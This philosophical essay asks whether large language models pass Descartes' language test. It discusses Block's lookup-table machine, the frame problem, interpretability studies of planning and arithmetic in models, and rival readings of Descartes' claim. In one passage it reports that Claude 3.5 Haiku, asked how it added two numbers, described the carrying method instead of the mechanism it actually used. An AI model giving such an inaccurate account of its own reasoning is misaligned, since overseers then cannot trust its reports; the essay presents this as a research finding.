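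Abramson thinks Descartes assumed in this passage that a machine without reason must always give the same response to the same stimulus, and could behave properly only in a number of circumstances fixed when it was built. A language model doesn't fit the first assumption. It will usually word its answer differently when asked the same question twice, and it may give a quite different answer if the user has told it something in between. The different wording means little, because a program can easily choose among phrases at random. A change caused by what the user said is a much better example of what Descartes meant by *diversement*.

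Descartes' account does include some freedom. Carchidi finds it in the phrase about using words to "declare our thoughts", which he takes to mean that the speaker does so voluntarily. That is a fair reading, but the phrase belongs to the first formulation, which no judge could apply. Descartes also warns in the *Discourse*, and later in the letter to Newcastle, against confusing speech with signs of passion, so speech must not be controlled by hunger or fear. This is a much weaker requirement than freedom from stimuli in general, and a model that has no hunger or fear automatically meets it. Descartes did believe that the will is free, but he did not ask the judge to detect that freedom.

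Carchidi makes the charge more concrete by saying that a model will not decide to stay silent, change how it produces words, or start a conversation. Newer systems have begun to do some of this. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The next month OpenAI introduced a feature in which ChatGPT does research overnight and presents the results in the morning, before the user has asked anything that day.

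Carchidi can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the instructions, because he says that a model will not do these things "absent internal or external instructions to the contrary". But with this exception, no behaviour could count against the charge, since we can attribute anything a machine does to something inside it. Chomsky made the same complaint about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli. Chomsky wrote in 1959 that Skinner had stretched the word so far that "stimuli are no longer part of the outside physical world". Carchidi seems to stretch the word in the same direction when he says that a combination of internal and external stimuli controls a model.

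He could answer that the two cases differ because engineers can trace a model's output to its program and input, while nobody has done this for a person. That is true, and it may well matter to what produces the words, but someone who is only listening cannot observe it.

### Is thought part of the test?

Carchidi concedes that models are plausibly unbounded in the weak sense, but he denies that they are in the strong sense, mostly for reasons from linguistics. Critics had found, for example, that models inconsistently classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Others had argued that models could learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language follows, although one study he cites found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, learned them less efficiently than languages with natural rules.

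These are reasons to doubt that models learn language as children do, but they have little bearing on Descartes' test. He thought even the dullest people pass it, and they might judge grammar very poorly. He also would not have failed someone for being able to learn a language that nobody speaks.

Cordemoy agreed with his neighbour that "rain" should mean the landlord. Giving words new meanings in this way is a better test of whether a speaker can do more than reshuffle familiar phrases. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale, giving models tasks in invented languages, including translation. GPT-4o and two other models scored far above random strings of letters. Random strings are easy to beat, and a high score would not prove that a model has thoughts, but it is hard to see how a model that only reshuffled familiar phrases could beat them.

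The language test was supposed to let us infer thought from words. If the strong sense requires us to know already that there is thought behind the words, it can't help us make that inference.

### The magpie's titbit

The third charge is arguably the most Cartesian. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Carchidi says that the result is merely functional. Descartes said much the same of the magpie's good-day in his letter to Newcastle, though Carchidi does not connect the two.

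The comparison is good up to a point, but the aim of pleasing users doesn't explain a model's answers as fully as the hope of a treat explains what the magpie says. Suppose you ask why your bread hasn't risen, and the model asks whether you dissolved the yeast in boiling water. The aim of pleasing you would explain a question about the flour equally well. To explain why the model asked about the water, you also have to mention that boiling water kills the yeast that makes bread rise.

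Descartes did not say that fitting speech must have no purpose. Most talk has one. The man who shouts that there is a ladder behind the barn wants to save someone's life, and a waiter who describes the soup is serving his employer's purpose more than his own. Carchidi could say that the waiter, unlike a model, also talks when he has nothing to gain. But you can chat idly with a model too, and its replies will suit the chat. Carchidi would call even these replies functional, because the company trained the model to satisfy people who want to chat. By that standard, the waiter's small talk might be functional too, depending on why he learned to make it.

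### Would people pass?

Much human speech does not look very creative. We say "fine, thanks" without considering how we are, and Carchidi grants that stock phrases make up a disproportionate share of speech. He replies that what matters is the ability to produce new sentences, even if we seldom use it. This is reasonable, and we should judge a model by its ability too.

He is also right that the setting of a Turing test limits the machine, which has to take part and speaks when somebody writes to it. But Jones and Bergen applied nearly the same rules to their human witnesses, who could not write first and could send only one message at a time. A human witness could have walked out of the experiment, but a judge could not have learned this from the messages of one who stayed.

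The freedom Chomsky describes is no easier to observe in a person. If a friend sees a red chair and mentions her aunt, we cannot tell from the remark whether she chose it freely or whether the chair set off a memory that made her say it. Gassendi thought that impulse lay behind everything people say, and nothing in an ordinary conversation could prove him wrong. Carchidi says that human behaviour is the baseline for these observations. If so, people meet the standard because Chomsky drew it from them, and nobody has separately tested whether their speech is uncaused.

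## What produces the words: stored answers, general methods and copied speech

Descartes thought no machine could hold enough separate organs to converse. A language model that replies appropriately to almost anything must therefore either store a vast number of ready-made replies or produce its replies in some way he did not consider.

### A conversation from a list

The American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of the first kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations that would fit into an hour is also finite. Block imagines a large, well-funded team going through them all and keeping those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would.

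Suppose a judge types "Do you like my hat?" The machine finds every conversation on its list that begins with this sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line, "Yes, where did you buy it?" The judge types "My sister gave it to me." The machine then finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints its fourth line.

For an hour, this machine can answer anything anyone might say, whereas Leibniz's automaton was sure of a good reply only to what its maker knew people would say. Block still thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and the machine only found it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and that looking up every answer is not enough. He doesn't require the process to resemble ours, and would call Martians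 intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to believe about the first hour of conversation, because the programmers have supplied a sensible answer to everything that could be said in that time. After that the machine has nothing left to say, but Block points out that people also run out eventually, since nobody could keep a conversation going for five hundred years.

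### Counting the answers

Block knew that his machine was far too big to build. He used an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ (a one followed by thirty zeros) grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

Even a conversation much shorter than an hour has too many possible versions to store. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 of them. Each place in a string of twenty tokens can hold any of the 50,000, so there are 50,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

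Nearly all these strings are nonsense, so a fairer count would include only sensible remarks. Suppose a judge has just ten sensible choices for each word, given the words before it. A hundred-word remark, which takes less than a minute to say, could then have 10¹⁰⁰ forms. The machine needs only one reply to each, but even if every atom stored a reply, it would take 10²⁰ universes to hold them all.

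A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give 70 billion parameters for the largest version of Llama 2 and 340 billion for PaLM 2, and mention a rumour that GPT-4 has well over a trillion. Newer models may be larger, but even a thousandfold increase would make no difference here.

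| What we are counting | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Parameters in a large language model | 10¹² |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ |
| Strings of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 10⁹⁴ |
| Remarks of 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Conversations in Block's hour | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

Block also describes a machine that avoids much of the list's repetition by storing a tree instead. The tree holds a single reply to each remark, and each reply branches into everything the judge might say next. But if the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ branches by Block's figures.

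A builder could save much more space by letting many remarks share one reply. "Are you keeping well?" and "How is your health these days?" can both get the reply "Very well, thank you." But the machine would then have to work out from the words that the two questions mean the same. Looking this up wouldn't save space, because a list of all the remarks that mean the same would be as long as the list the builder was trying to shorten.

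So any machine that fits in the universe and can answer whatever we say, without its maker knowing our questions beforehand, cannot rely on stored answers alone and must compute its replies. Descartes was right that no machine could hold a separate organ for every answer. He gave no figure for how many organs it would need, but we can now give one that is more than large enough to support his claim. It also follows from this figure that a machine that does converse cannot work in the way he described.

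Block accepts the arithmetic but says it doesn't matter, because he is asking what intelligence is and needs his machine only to be logically possible. He even imagines a region where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes would fit inside a head. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it gives us no reason to suspect that the machines we actually talk to work this way. If we know that a machine fits in a building, we can rule out Block's list by talking to it.

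Intelligence could be defined as the ability to reply sensibly without such an explosion of possibilities. Block rightly answers that anyone who defines it this way has conceded his point, since the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside. Another of his examples, which the count does not exclude, is a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. He thinks that it would not be intelligent either, but he gives this only as an opinion, and it is much less obvious than in the case of the list. Computing a reply may not be the same as thinking of one, since a pocket calculator also computes its answers.

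### One machine for many tasks

In the 1640s, while Descartes was still alive, the young French mathematician Blaise Pascal built an adding machine that could give answers he had never thought of. It had numbered wheels, each of which moved the next wheel on by one when it passed nine. With six wheels, such a machine can add any two whole numbers whose total is less than a million. It can therefore do about 500 billion different additions, with no separate part for any of them.

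But Pascal's machine could only add, and he would have had to build a different machine for a different kind of task. Descartes lacked the idea of a machine that can take on new tasks without new parts. Alan Turing described one in 1936. His universal machine reads a coded description of any other machine of the same general type and then does whatever that machine would do. Block, in a later essay, says it contains "in mathematical form, the essence of the programmable digital computer". Vaucanson's flute player needed a new pinned barrel for each new set of tunes, whereas a computer is more like a flute player that accepts any barrel and can also cut new ones for itself.

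Wheeler adds a fourth type to his three kinds of Cartesian machine to cover this. A "type-d" machine carries out general-purpose reasoning. His example is the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which compared the current state with a goal and searched for steps that would reduce the difference. If you are in Paris and the goal is to be in Leiden, the difference is distance, and a coach would reduce it. You are not at the coach stop, so the next step is to get there. The same procedure can plan a journey or prove a theorem, as long as someone describes the problem in the right form.

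Computers showed that a fixed set of parts could perform endless tasks, so it is no longer true that a machine's organs need a particular disposition for each particular action. But a computer does nothing without a program, and it was still unknown whether anyone could find one that would hold a conversation.

### The bomb on the wagon

In 2008, Wheeler did not think that type-d machines had answered Descartes. A machine that can use anything it has stored for any purpose faces the frame problem, which is how to find the few things that matter at the moment. The problem was originally a narrower puzzle in formal logic about how to describe everything an action leaves unchanged.

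Wheeler explains it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot needs its power source, which is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. It pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot checks every side effect of its plans before acting, and it never moves because the side effects are endless. For instance, taking the power source away changes the number of objects in the room, which hardly ever matters but occasionally might.

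Rules of thumb about what matters don't obviously help, because the robot would need more rules to decide which of them mattered now.

Special-purpose machines avoid the frame problem. Barbara Webb built a robot that imitates a female cricket. The circuits that steer it towards a male respond only to the rhythm of the male's song, so it does not need a way to work out which sounds are relevant. But Wheeler thought that a collection of such mechanisms could not explain how people switch so easily from one kind of task to another. Explaining that would require mechanising general-purpose reason, which brings back the frame problem. He had some hope for artificial networks that could rearrange their own parts as they worked, but concluded that Descartes' challenge was "essentially unanswered".

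The narrow puzzle is now "more-or-less solved" for research that uses formal logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Language models have also changed the position on the wider problem, which was the one that worried Wheeler. If you describe the wagon to a current model, its answer will be to deal with the bomb first, though this proves little because Dennett's story is well known. But if you ask how to get a tablecloth into the wash when a cat is asleep on it, the answer will mention the cat and not the number of objects on the table. Ordinary conversation requires this kind of selection in nearly every sentence. A machine that couldn't do it would overlook relevant facts or never finish its answer, and current models seldom do either.

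Language models still make mistakes of this kind. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how they reason about actions, found three kinds of error, which it relates to well-known problems in AI. Models lose track of what an action leaves unchanged, miss its indirect effects, or overlook a condition it requires. The results also depended a good deal on the model. DeepSeek-V3 did best, while GPT-4o-mini sometimes did worse with the study's method than with an ordinary prompt. These weaknesses are real, but a better model reduces them, so they are not a barrier to all general-purpose machines.

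### How a model writes a sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time. Given "To be or not to", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "be" will probably get the highest. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Tokens are not always natural units of language. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4 divides "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

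The model calculates the probabilities by turning each token into a long list of numbers and passing these lists through many layers of simple calculation. An operation called attention updates each token's list with information from the others, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention helps connect "it" with the class rather than the student. Attention is also part of how models deal with the frame problem. The model doesn't need a way to select beforehand which earlier words to examine, because a fast computer can compare them all.

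Training sets the model's weights, without anyone writing rules for them. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Further training on sample conversations and on people's ratings turns the model into a chatbot.

People often say that such a system only predicts the next word, but this mistakes the task that shaped the system for a full description of what it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this mistake the redescription fallacy. The claim also ignores the system's later training. A novelist also writes one word after another, which tells us very little about how she chose the plot.

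### Rabbits and opposites

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They traced how these features affected one another, then altered them in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected.

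In one test the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

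Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the team set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. "Planning" seems a reasonable word for what they found, since the last word of a line influenced how the model built the rest of it. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may sometimes improvise.

They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. English has a privileged position as a kind of default, but a machine that stored separate replies for each language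 would not behave like this.

The model also completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, by combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A shortcut to "Austin" that it could have memorised from a similar sentence was present, but features for Texas were active as well. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

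Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. These examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how much of its conversation depends on them.

### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, completed short sums such as "226 − 68 =". It found that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a proper method, like the one children learn for subtracting in columns.

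Instead, the model used many narrow rules, each in a single unit of the network. One unit became active when the result lay between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range slightly more probable. Other units responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule was enough to produce 158, but many of them each raised its probability a little, and together they made it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

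They tested the explanation by switching units off. For each kind of sum, about 200 units (1.5 percent) in each later layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. When they disabled all the units that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. The model also makes mistakes that a proper method never would, mostly because the rules sometimes give the right answer too little support.

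These models had to produce the whole answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps. Many newer models write out such steps before they answer, and Millière and Buckner report that this lets them solve problems they cannot solve in a single pass through the network.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths through its network. One computed a rough total, near 92, and the other determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

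The part for adding a final 6 to a final 9 is very like an entry in a lookup table, and a child who learns "six and nine is fifteen" has one too. But the part was also active outside written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal numbers its volumes from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers substituted the part for adding 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998 instead.

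### One instrument or many?

Nikankin's rules resemble Descartes' organs in that each has a particular disposition and none of them understands subtraction. But in Descartes' machine one touch released one phrase, whereas the model combines many rules to produce each answer and reuses each rule in many answers. Even 300 parts that are either on or off have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine whose organs can combine therefore avoids the shortage of organs that Descartes described, although most combinations would be useless and training has to find the useful ones.

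A model also contains mechanisms that are general in a stronger sense. Millière and Buckner borrow the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between processes that depend on particular content and processes that don't. A model can continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" just by having learned the phrase, but concluding Q from "If P, then Q" and "P" requires a rule that works whatever P and Q are about. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a small network, with the same basic design as a language model, learned to follow chains of variables in simple programs, such as working out that *a* equals 7 if *a* equals *b* and *b* equals 7. The network began with shallow shortcuts and gradually developed a method that didn't depend on which variables or numbers it received.

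Millière and Buckner cite evidence that large models trained on ordinary text can form a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, but that their knowledge of the world sometimes overrides it. People have the same weakness. Many would accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, but the mistake is easy to miss because the conclusion is true.

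So a language model is neither a universal instrument in Descartes' sense nor a collection of separate organs. Wheeler had already met this difficulty with his self-rearranging networks, and suggested calling them "type-c.5". The contrast is still useful when we ask about a single task, because a machine that subtracts by narrow rules, unlike one with a general method, will go wrong on cases its rules don't cover. But the contrast doesn't separate machines from people, who also know some sums by heart and work out others. It also doesn't cleanly separate the parts of one model, since a narrow rule about 6 and 9 can help to date a journal.

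### Whose words are they?

Even if a machine computes its replies, everything good in them might come from people. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models stitch together pieces of human text based on probability, without understanding any of it. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made the phrase popular in 2021.

Block illustrates borrowed intelligence with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. The intelligence of Block's talking machine is borrowed in the same way, because every line in it comes from its programmers.

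Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI over cases of this. But a model cannot hold all the text it has learned from. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which is roughly 8 trillion characters. The 70 billion parameters of its largest version take up about 140 billion bytes in the usual format. Even if they only stored text, they could hold less than 2 percent of the training text uncompressed, and only a minority of it with very good compression.

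Researchers who have access to a model's training text can also measure novelty directly, by counting how many runs of several words in the model's output never occur in that text. Millière and Buckner conclude from research on novelty and memorisation that models produce new text and have a limited capacity to memorise. If each word had only ten sensible choices, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings of twenty words. Llama 2's training text can contain at most about 2 trillion strings of that length, so most of the sensible strings could not have been copied from it.

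A machine that chose words at random would produce more new strings than a good writer, so a useful measure of originality must also consider the quality of the text. A sentence can also paraphrase an old one in entirely new words. These measures refute the claim that models only recite, but not the narrower claim that they do well only on questions similar to those in their training data. Millière and Buckner take the narrower claim seriously because small changes in a problem's wording can make a model fail. Researchers have to test that claim task by task, using problems that are new in more than their wording.

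The charge that models got their language from us is true, but children also learn their words, and most of their facts, from other speakers. When Cordemoy denied that an echo speaks, he required only that a speaker use words appropriately, not that the speaker invent them. Block also rejects the idea that a designed machine's behavior displays only its designers' intelligence. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. In their earlier survey, Millière and Buckner add that many empiricist philosophers have thought that flexible copying of patterns from past experience could be the basis of intelligence and even of creativity.

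Language models need to copy more than children do. Models learn from far more words than any child hears, while the deaf children whom Goldin-Meadow and Mylander studied developed a system of signs although nobody around them had one to copy, which no chatbot has had to do. This is good evidence against the claim that models learn language as we do. But the language test concerns what a speaker can say in reply, and Descartes did not ask how long the dullest people had taken to learn to talk.

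## What kind of claim Descartes was making

Large language models appear to do what Descartes thought inconceivable for a machine, as *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out. Whether they prove him wrong depends on what he was claiming. He may only have meant that nobody had ever encountered a machine or an animal that could converse. He may have been predicting that no machine could hold enough parts to do it, or denying that matter could ever do it, in any arrangement. Or he may have been defining speech, so that words with no thought behind them would not count as speech, however well they suited the occasion.

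Some passages in Descartes support each of these readings. He probably never felt a need to choose between them, because in 1637 they all led to the same answer.

### What nobody had observed

Descartes told Henry More in 1649 that his main reason for denying thought to animals was that nobody had ever observed one using real speech. He had told Newcastle much the same. He also imagined a man raised among automata who learns from experience how to tell his machines from people. These passages suggest that Descartes was generalizing from observation.

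Descartes accepted facts of this kind. In the letter to More, in his *Correspondence*, he says that in physics he is satisfied only by reasons that are logically necessary or that we can know from experience alone. As examples of the second kind, he gives the facts that there is only one sun and that only one moon goes around the earth. We can learn how many moons the earth has only by looking, and finding a second would disprove the claim that there is one.

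In 1950, Alan Turing described the same habit of mind in his contemporaries. He thought that people who said a machine could never fall in love or learn from experience were mostly generalizing from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each did one narrow job and was useless for a slightly different one, so people supposed that all machines had to be like that. A visitor to the fountains at Saint-Germain could have drawn the same conclusion from the mechanical Neptune there.

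This account of Descartes fits what he says about animals better than what he says about machines. The man who learned from experience is a character in a story, and Descartes does not report having questioned any automata himself. He also argues in the *Discourse* that machines must fail because they cannot have enough organs, an argument he would not have needed if he were only reporting what people had seen.

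Even for animals, the observation proves less than Descartes wanted. Three weeks before he wrote to Newcastle, he joked in a letter to Chanut that he should have been as wise as monkeys and kept quiet instead of publishing books. Some people were said to believe that monkeys can speak but don't, so that nobody will make them work. If that were true, people would still never have heard a monkey speak, which is the observation Descartes relied on.

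If Descartes was generalizing, a single machine that converses refutes his claim about machines. It doesn't affect his claim about animals or explain why earlier machines could not talk.

### A bet about organs

Wheeler thinks Descartes was making a "scientifically informed empirical bet". As far as Descartes could judge, nobody could fit enough special-purpose mechanisms into one machine, but on Wheeler's reading he accepted that later science might show otherwise. Wheeler takes this reading from Cottingham, and both rely on the practical sense of "morally impossible".

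*Cartesian dualism* (Cottingham, 2006; chapter first published in 1992) gives a broader reason for reading Descartes this way. Cottingham finds theological, metaphysical and scientific considerations behind Descartes' dualism. The metaphysical arguments seem to leave no possibility that dualism is false, but when Descartes discusses the mind as a scientist, Cottingham finds him much less dogmatic and more willing to let evidence count.

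In a later essay, *The Immaterial Soul and the Embodied Human Being*, Cottingham asks whether Descartes would have hesitated to bring in an immaterial soul if he had known that the brain contains many billions of connections. Cottingham admits that this is speculation, but the question is sensible if Descartes' argument depended on how many parts a machine could have. It would be a strange question if he thought that no amount of matter could reason. *Can Machines Philosophize?* adds that the number of parameters in large models has approached the number of synapses in a human brain, although the usual estimates put the number of synapses about a hundred times higher. Either number might have made Descartes hesitate.

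Descartes also defended this general way of arguing in a letter of February 1638 to Vatier, a Jesuit at his old school. He wrote that people don't always need a proof from first principles before they accept something. As an example, he said that whoever first claimed that the moon gets its light from the sun presumably had no support for the idea except that it easily explains the moon's phases, and everybody has believed it since. The same reasoning could justify believing in a soul, because a soul would explain conversation and bodily organs apparently could not.

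But Descartes sounds more certain than someone making a bet at the end of Part V, where he concludes that the rational soul "cannot be derived in any way from the potentiality of matter" and that God must create it specially. An estimate of how many organs would fit in a machine is weak support for a claim as strong as "in any way." He also never names a discovery that would change his mind. Wheeler openly calls his own hope for networks that rearrange themselves a bet too, and says we should balance it against Descartes'.

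Another difficulty for the practical reading is who builds the machines. The translation in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* inserts "God-made" in brackets before "humanlike machines". This suits the context, because Descartes has just described the body as a machine that God made. If he means God's machines as well as ours, "impossible for all practical purposes" can't just mean that no craftsman could build one. He must be making a probable judgment about what would fit inside a body, whoever built it.

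If this was his claim, Descartes has turned out to be wrong, although he was right that no machine could have a separate organ for every remark.

### What matter could never do

González (2019), in *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem*, reads Descartes as making a much stronger claim, that thinking machines are impossible in principle. On this reading, Descartes argues that machines are physical things, that physical things can produce only a finite and inflexible range of words, and that nothing so limited can think.

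Descartes had concluded that the mind is not material before he published the two tests, and he said so in two earlier passages that don't mention speech. Cottingham quotes the first, from the *Rules* of about 1628, where Descartes says that the power by which we know things is purely spiritual, and as distinct from the body as blood is from bone. The second is a letter to Jean de Silhon from May 1637, just before the *Discourse* came out, in which he explained the book's argument. A man who doubts everything material still cannot doubt that he himself exists, and Descartes inferred from this that the man's soul is not material.

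But dualism alone doesn't establish González's second step. Even if no body can think, a body might still answer questions, as Leibniz believed. To rule this out, Descartes must add that only thinking could produce the answers, and his only reason for that in Part V is that a machine would have too few organs. So the stronger claim about speech still depends on the claim about the number of organs, which Cottingham and Wheeler call a bet.

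Much of the case for the stronger claim rests on the words "one cannot conceive", but the French is less definite than the English. Descartes writes that one can *bien concevoir* ("readily conceive") a machine that utters words, *mais non pas* ("but not") that it arranges them to answer everything. Because he doesn't repeat the verb, the sentence leaves unclear whether he means that we cannot conceive of such a machine at all, or only that we cannot readily conceive of one, which an inventor could accept and still try to build it.

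Even if Descartes meant that a talking machine was inconceivable, he later warned against drawing the conclusion that González needs. More had suggested that God could empty a container and still keep its sides apart. Descartes thought this was contradictory, because he thought extended space without matter made no sense. Yet he told More that although God can do whatever Descartes conceives to be possible, he was "not so rash as to assert the converse", and that our mind "is not the measure of reality or of truth". He never points to any contradiction in the idea of a talking machine, so he had even less reason to say that God could not make one.

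The word *moralement* also makes it harder to read Descartes as denying the possibility altogether, and anyone who reads him that way needs another interpretation of the word. Wheeler names Baker and Morris as offering one. Since they also hold that Descartes' machines can "see" and "feel pain", on their view any limit in principle on what machines can do would have to lie above sensation.

Cottingham doubts that Descartes proved his dualism. Someone who knows no chemistry can doubt that carbohydrates exist while being sure that the potato on the plate does. It doesn't follow that the potato could exist without carbohydrates. In the same way, a man who doubts his body but not himself may still need the body in order to exist. Descartes also argued that the mind can't be a body because bodies have parts and the mind has none. Cottingham replies that we often notice conflicting elements in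 ourselves, as when an impulse goes against our better judgment.

If Descartes meant that matter could never produce fitting answers, a single machine that produces them proves him wrong. But if he meant that matter can never think, he can accept that the machine gives fitting answers and still deny that it thinks.

### What counts as speech

When Descartes first states the language test, he describes speech as declaring our thoughts to others. He told Henry More that real speech indicates something that belongs to thought alone and not to natural impulse. Taken strictly, these passages define speech as the expression of thought, so nothing that a machine without thoughts produces is speech.

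Carchidi reads the *Discourse* partly in this way, and Locke also required a speaker to have ideas behind his words.

No machine could ever refute this claim. Suppose the law defines a genuine crown as one struck by the royal mint. A forger can copy the weight, the portrait and the ring of the metal, and the coin still won't be genuine. But the definition doesn't help a shopkeeper find out whether the mint struck a particular crown. He can only weigh it and look at it, and once forgers have learned to match the weight, weighing it no longer shows whether it is genuine, even though the definition is still true.

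Descartes called speech a *sign* of thought, so he must also have had in mind something that a listener, such as the shopkeeper, can hear and judge. The second statement of the test supplies it.

*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) objects to the definition on different grounds, arguing that people and chatbots do not merely simulate conversation. It treats conversation as something that happens between the parties when they address each other, respond, object and change what is meant. On this view, all of this can really happen whether or not the machine is conscious. Similarly, a chess program plays real games, although a program that simulates a dinner does not produce food.

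Conversation seems more like chess than like dinner. A defender of the definition can easily accept this by granting that machines can have conversations and keeping the word "speech" for people who declare their thoughts. But then a real conversation doesn't show that both parties think, which is what Descartes had hoped to show.

Part V is best read as a conjecture about how many organs a machine would need to behave like a person. Descartes was already sure, for other reasons, that matter cannot think, which may explain why he estimated the number so loosely and never considered how a machine might need fewer.

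### Two premises

The dispute over language models is easier to follow if we set out how the test and the dualism fit together:

- P1: Whatever answers the sense of everything people say to it has reason.
- P2: No machine has reason.
- Therefore, no machine answers the sense of everything people say to it.

The conclusion follows, so if a machine does answer everything, at least one premise is false. The logic doesn't tell us which one.

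P1 is the language test, used as a positive sign of reason. P2 comes from Descartes' view of matter. He also argued for the conclusion separately, from the limits of what organs can do. That argument was his main support for P1, because if no arrangement of organs can produce the answers, something else must. A machine that converses therefore removes his main support for P1. P1 could still be true, but anyone who believes it would need a new reason.

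La Mettrie's followers reject P2. They say that the machine's answers show reason, as human answers always have, and that Descartes was wrong only about what can have it. Wheeler notes that the early AI researchers changed surprisingly little else. They kept Descartes' idea of reason as a general-purpose faculty and tried to build it.

Those who deny that models think reject P1. They hold that machines now give fitting answers without reason, just as clocks keep time without understanding it.

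Rapaport describes the same division over Turing's test. Some people believe that language models have passed it and so show signs of intelligence, some believe that the models have passed but are not intelligent, and others deny that any model has passed. For Descartes' test, the equivalent of the third view would be to keep both premises and deny that any machine really answers everything, but it is increasingly hard to find a remark that a good model can't answer.

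Descartes' argument concerns only mere machines, so he could also have kept both premises by saying that God might join a soul to a computer. He believed that God does this for every human body, and he told More that it was less astonishing for animals to lack minds than for every human body to contain one. The idea is awkward when a company can start ten thousand copies of a model and shut them down the same day, but dualism doesn't rule it out.

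More conversation won't settle the matter. Suppose two people watch a model work out why somebody's bread hasn't risen. One concludes that machines can reason, and the other that baking advice doesn't take reason. If the model then explains a joke, the first will again conclude that machines can reason, and the second that explaining jokes doesn't take reason either. Carchidi quotes the philosopher James McGilvray, who makes a similar point about Turing's test. If a machine passed, McGilvray says, "no fact of the matter has been determined", though we would have one reason to start talking about thinking machines.

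### Understanding from the inside

González argues in detail for dropping P1. His main target is SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, a program that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described in 1977. A script is a standard sequence of events, such as going into a pub, ordering a drink, paying and leaving. In one of González's stories, a woman called Flor realises at the supermarket till that she has lost her wallet. A program with scripts for supermarkets and shopping can fill in what the story leaves out, and so answer questions about it. Schank and Abelson thought that such answers were a sign of understanding, and that people also understand stories by matching them to thousands of scripts.

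SAM is similar to the machine in the *Discourse* because it needs a script for each kind of situation. But González thinks it would understand nothing even if it had a script for every situation. He argues that understanding a sentence means knowing what it means and being aware of its meaning, and that we are aware of a meaning only from a first-person viewpoint. Programmed machines have no such viewpoint, he concludes, so they don't understand.

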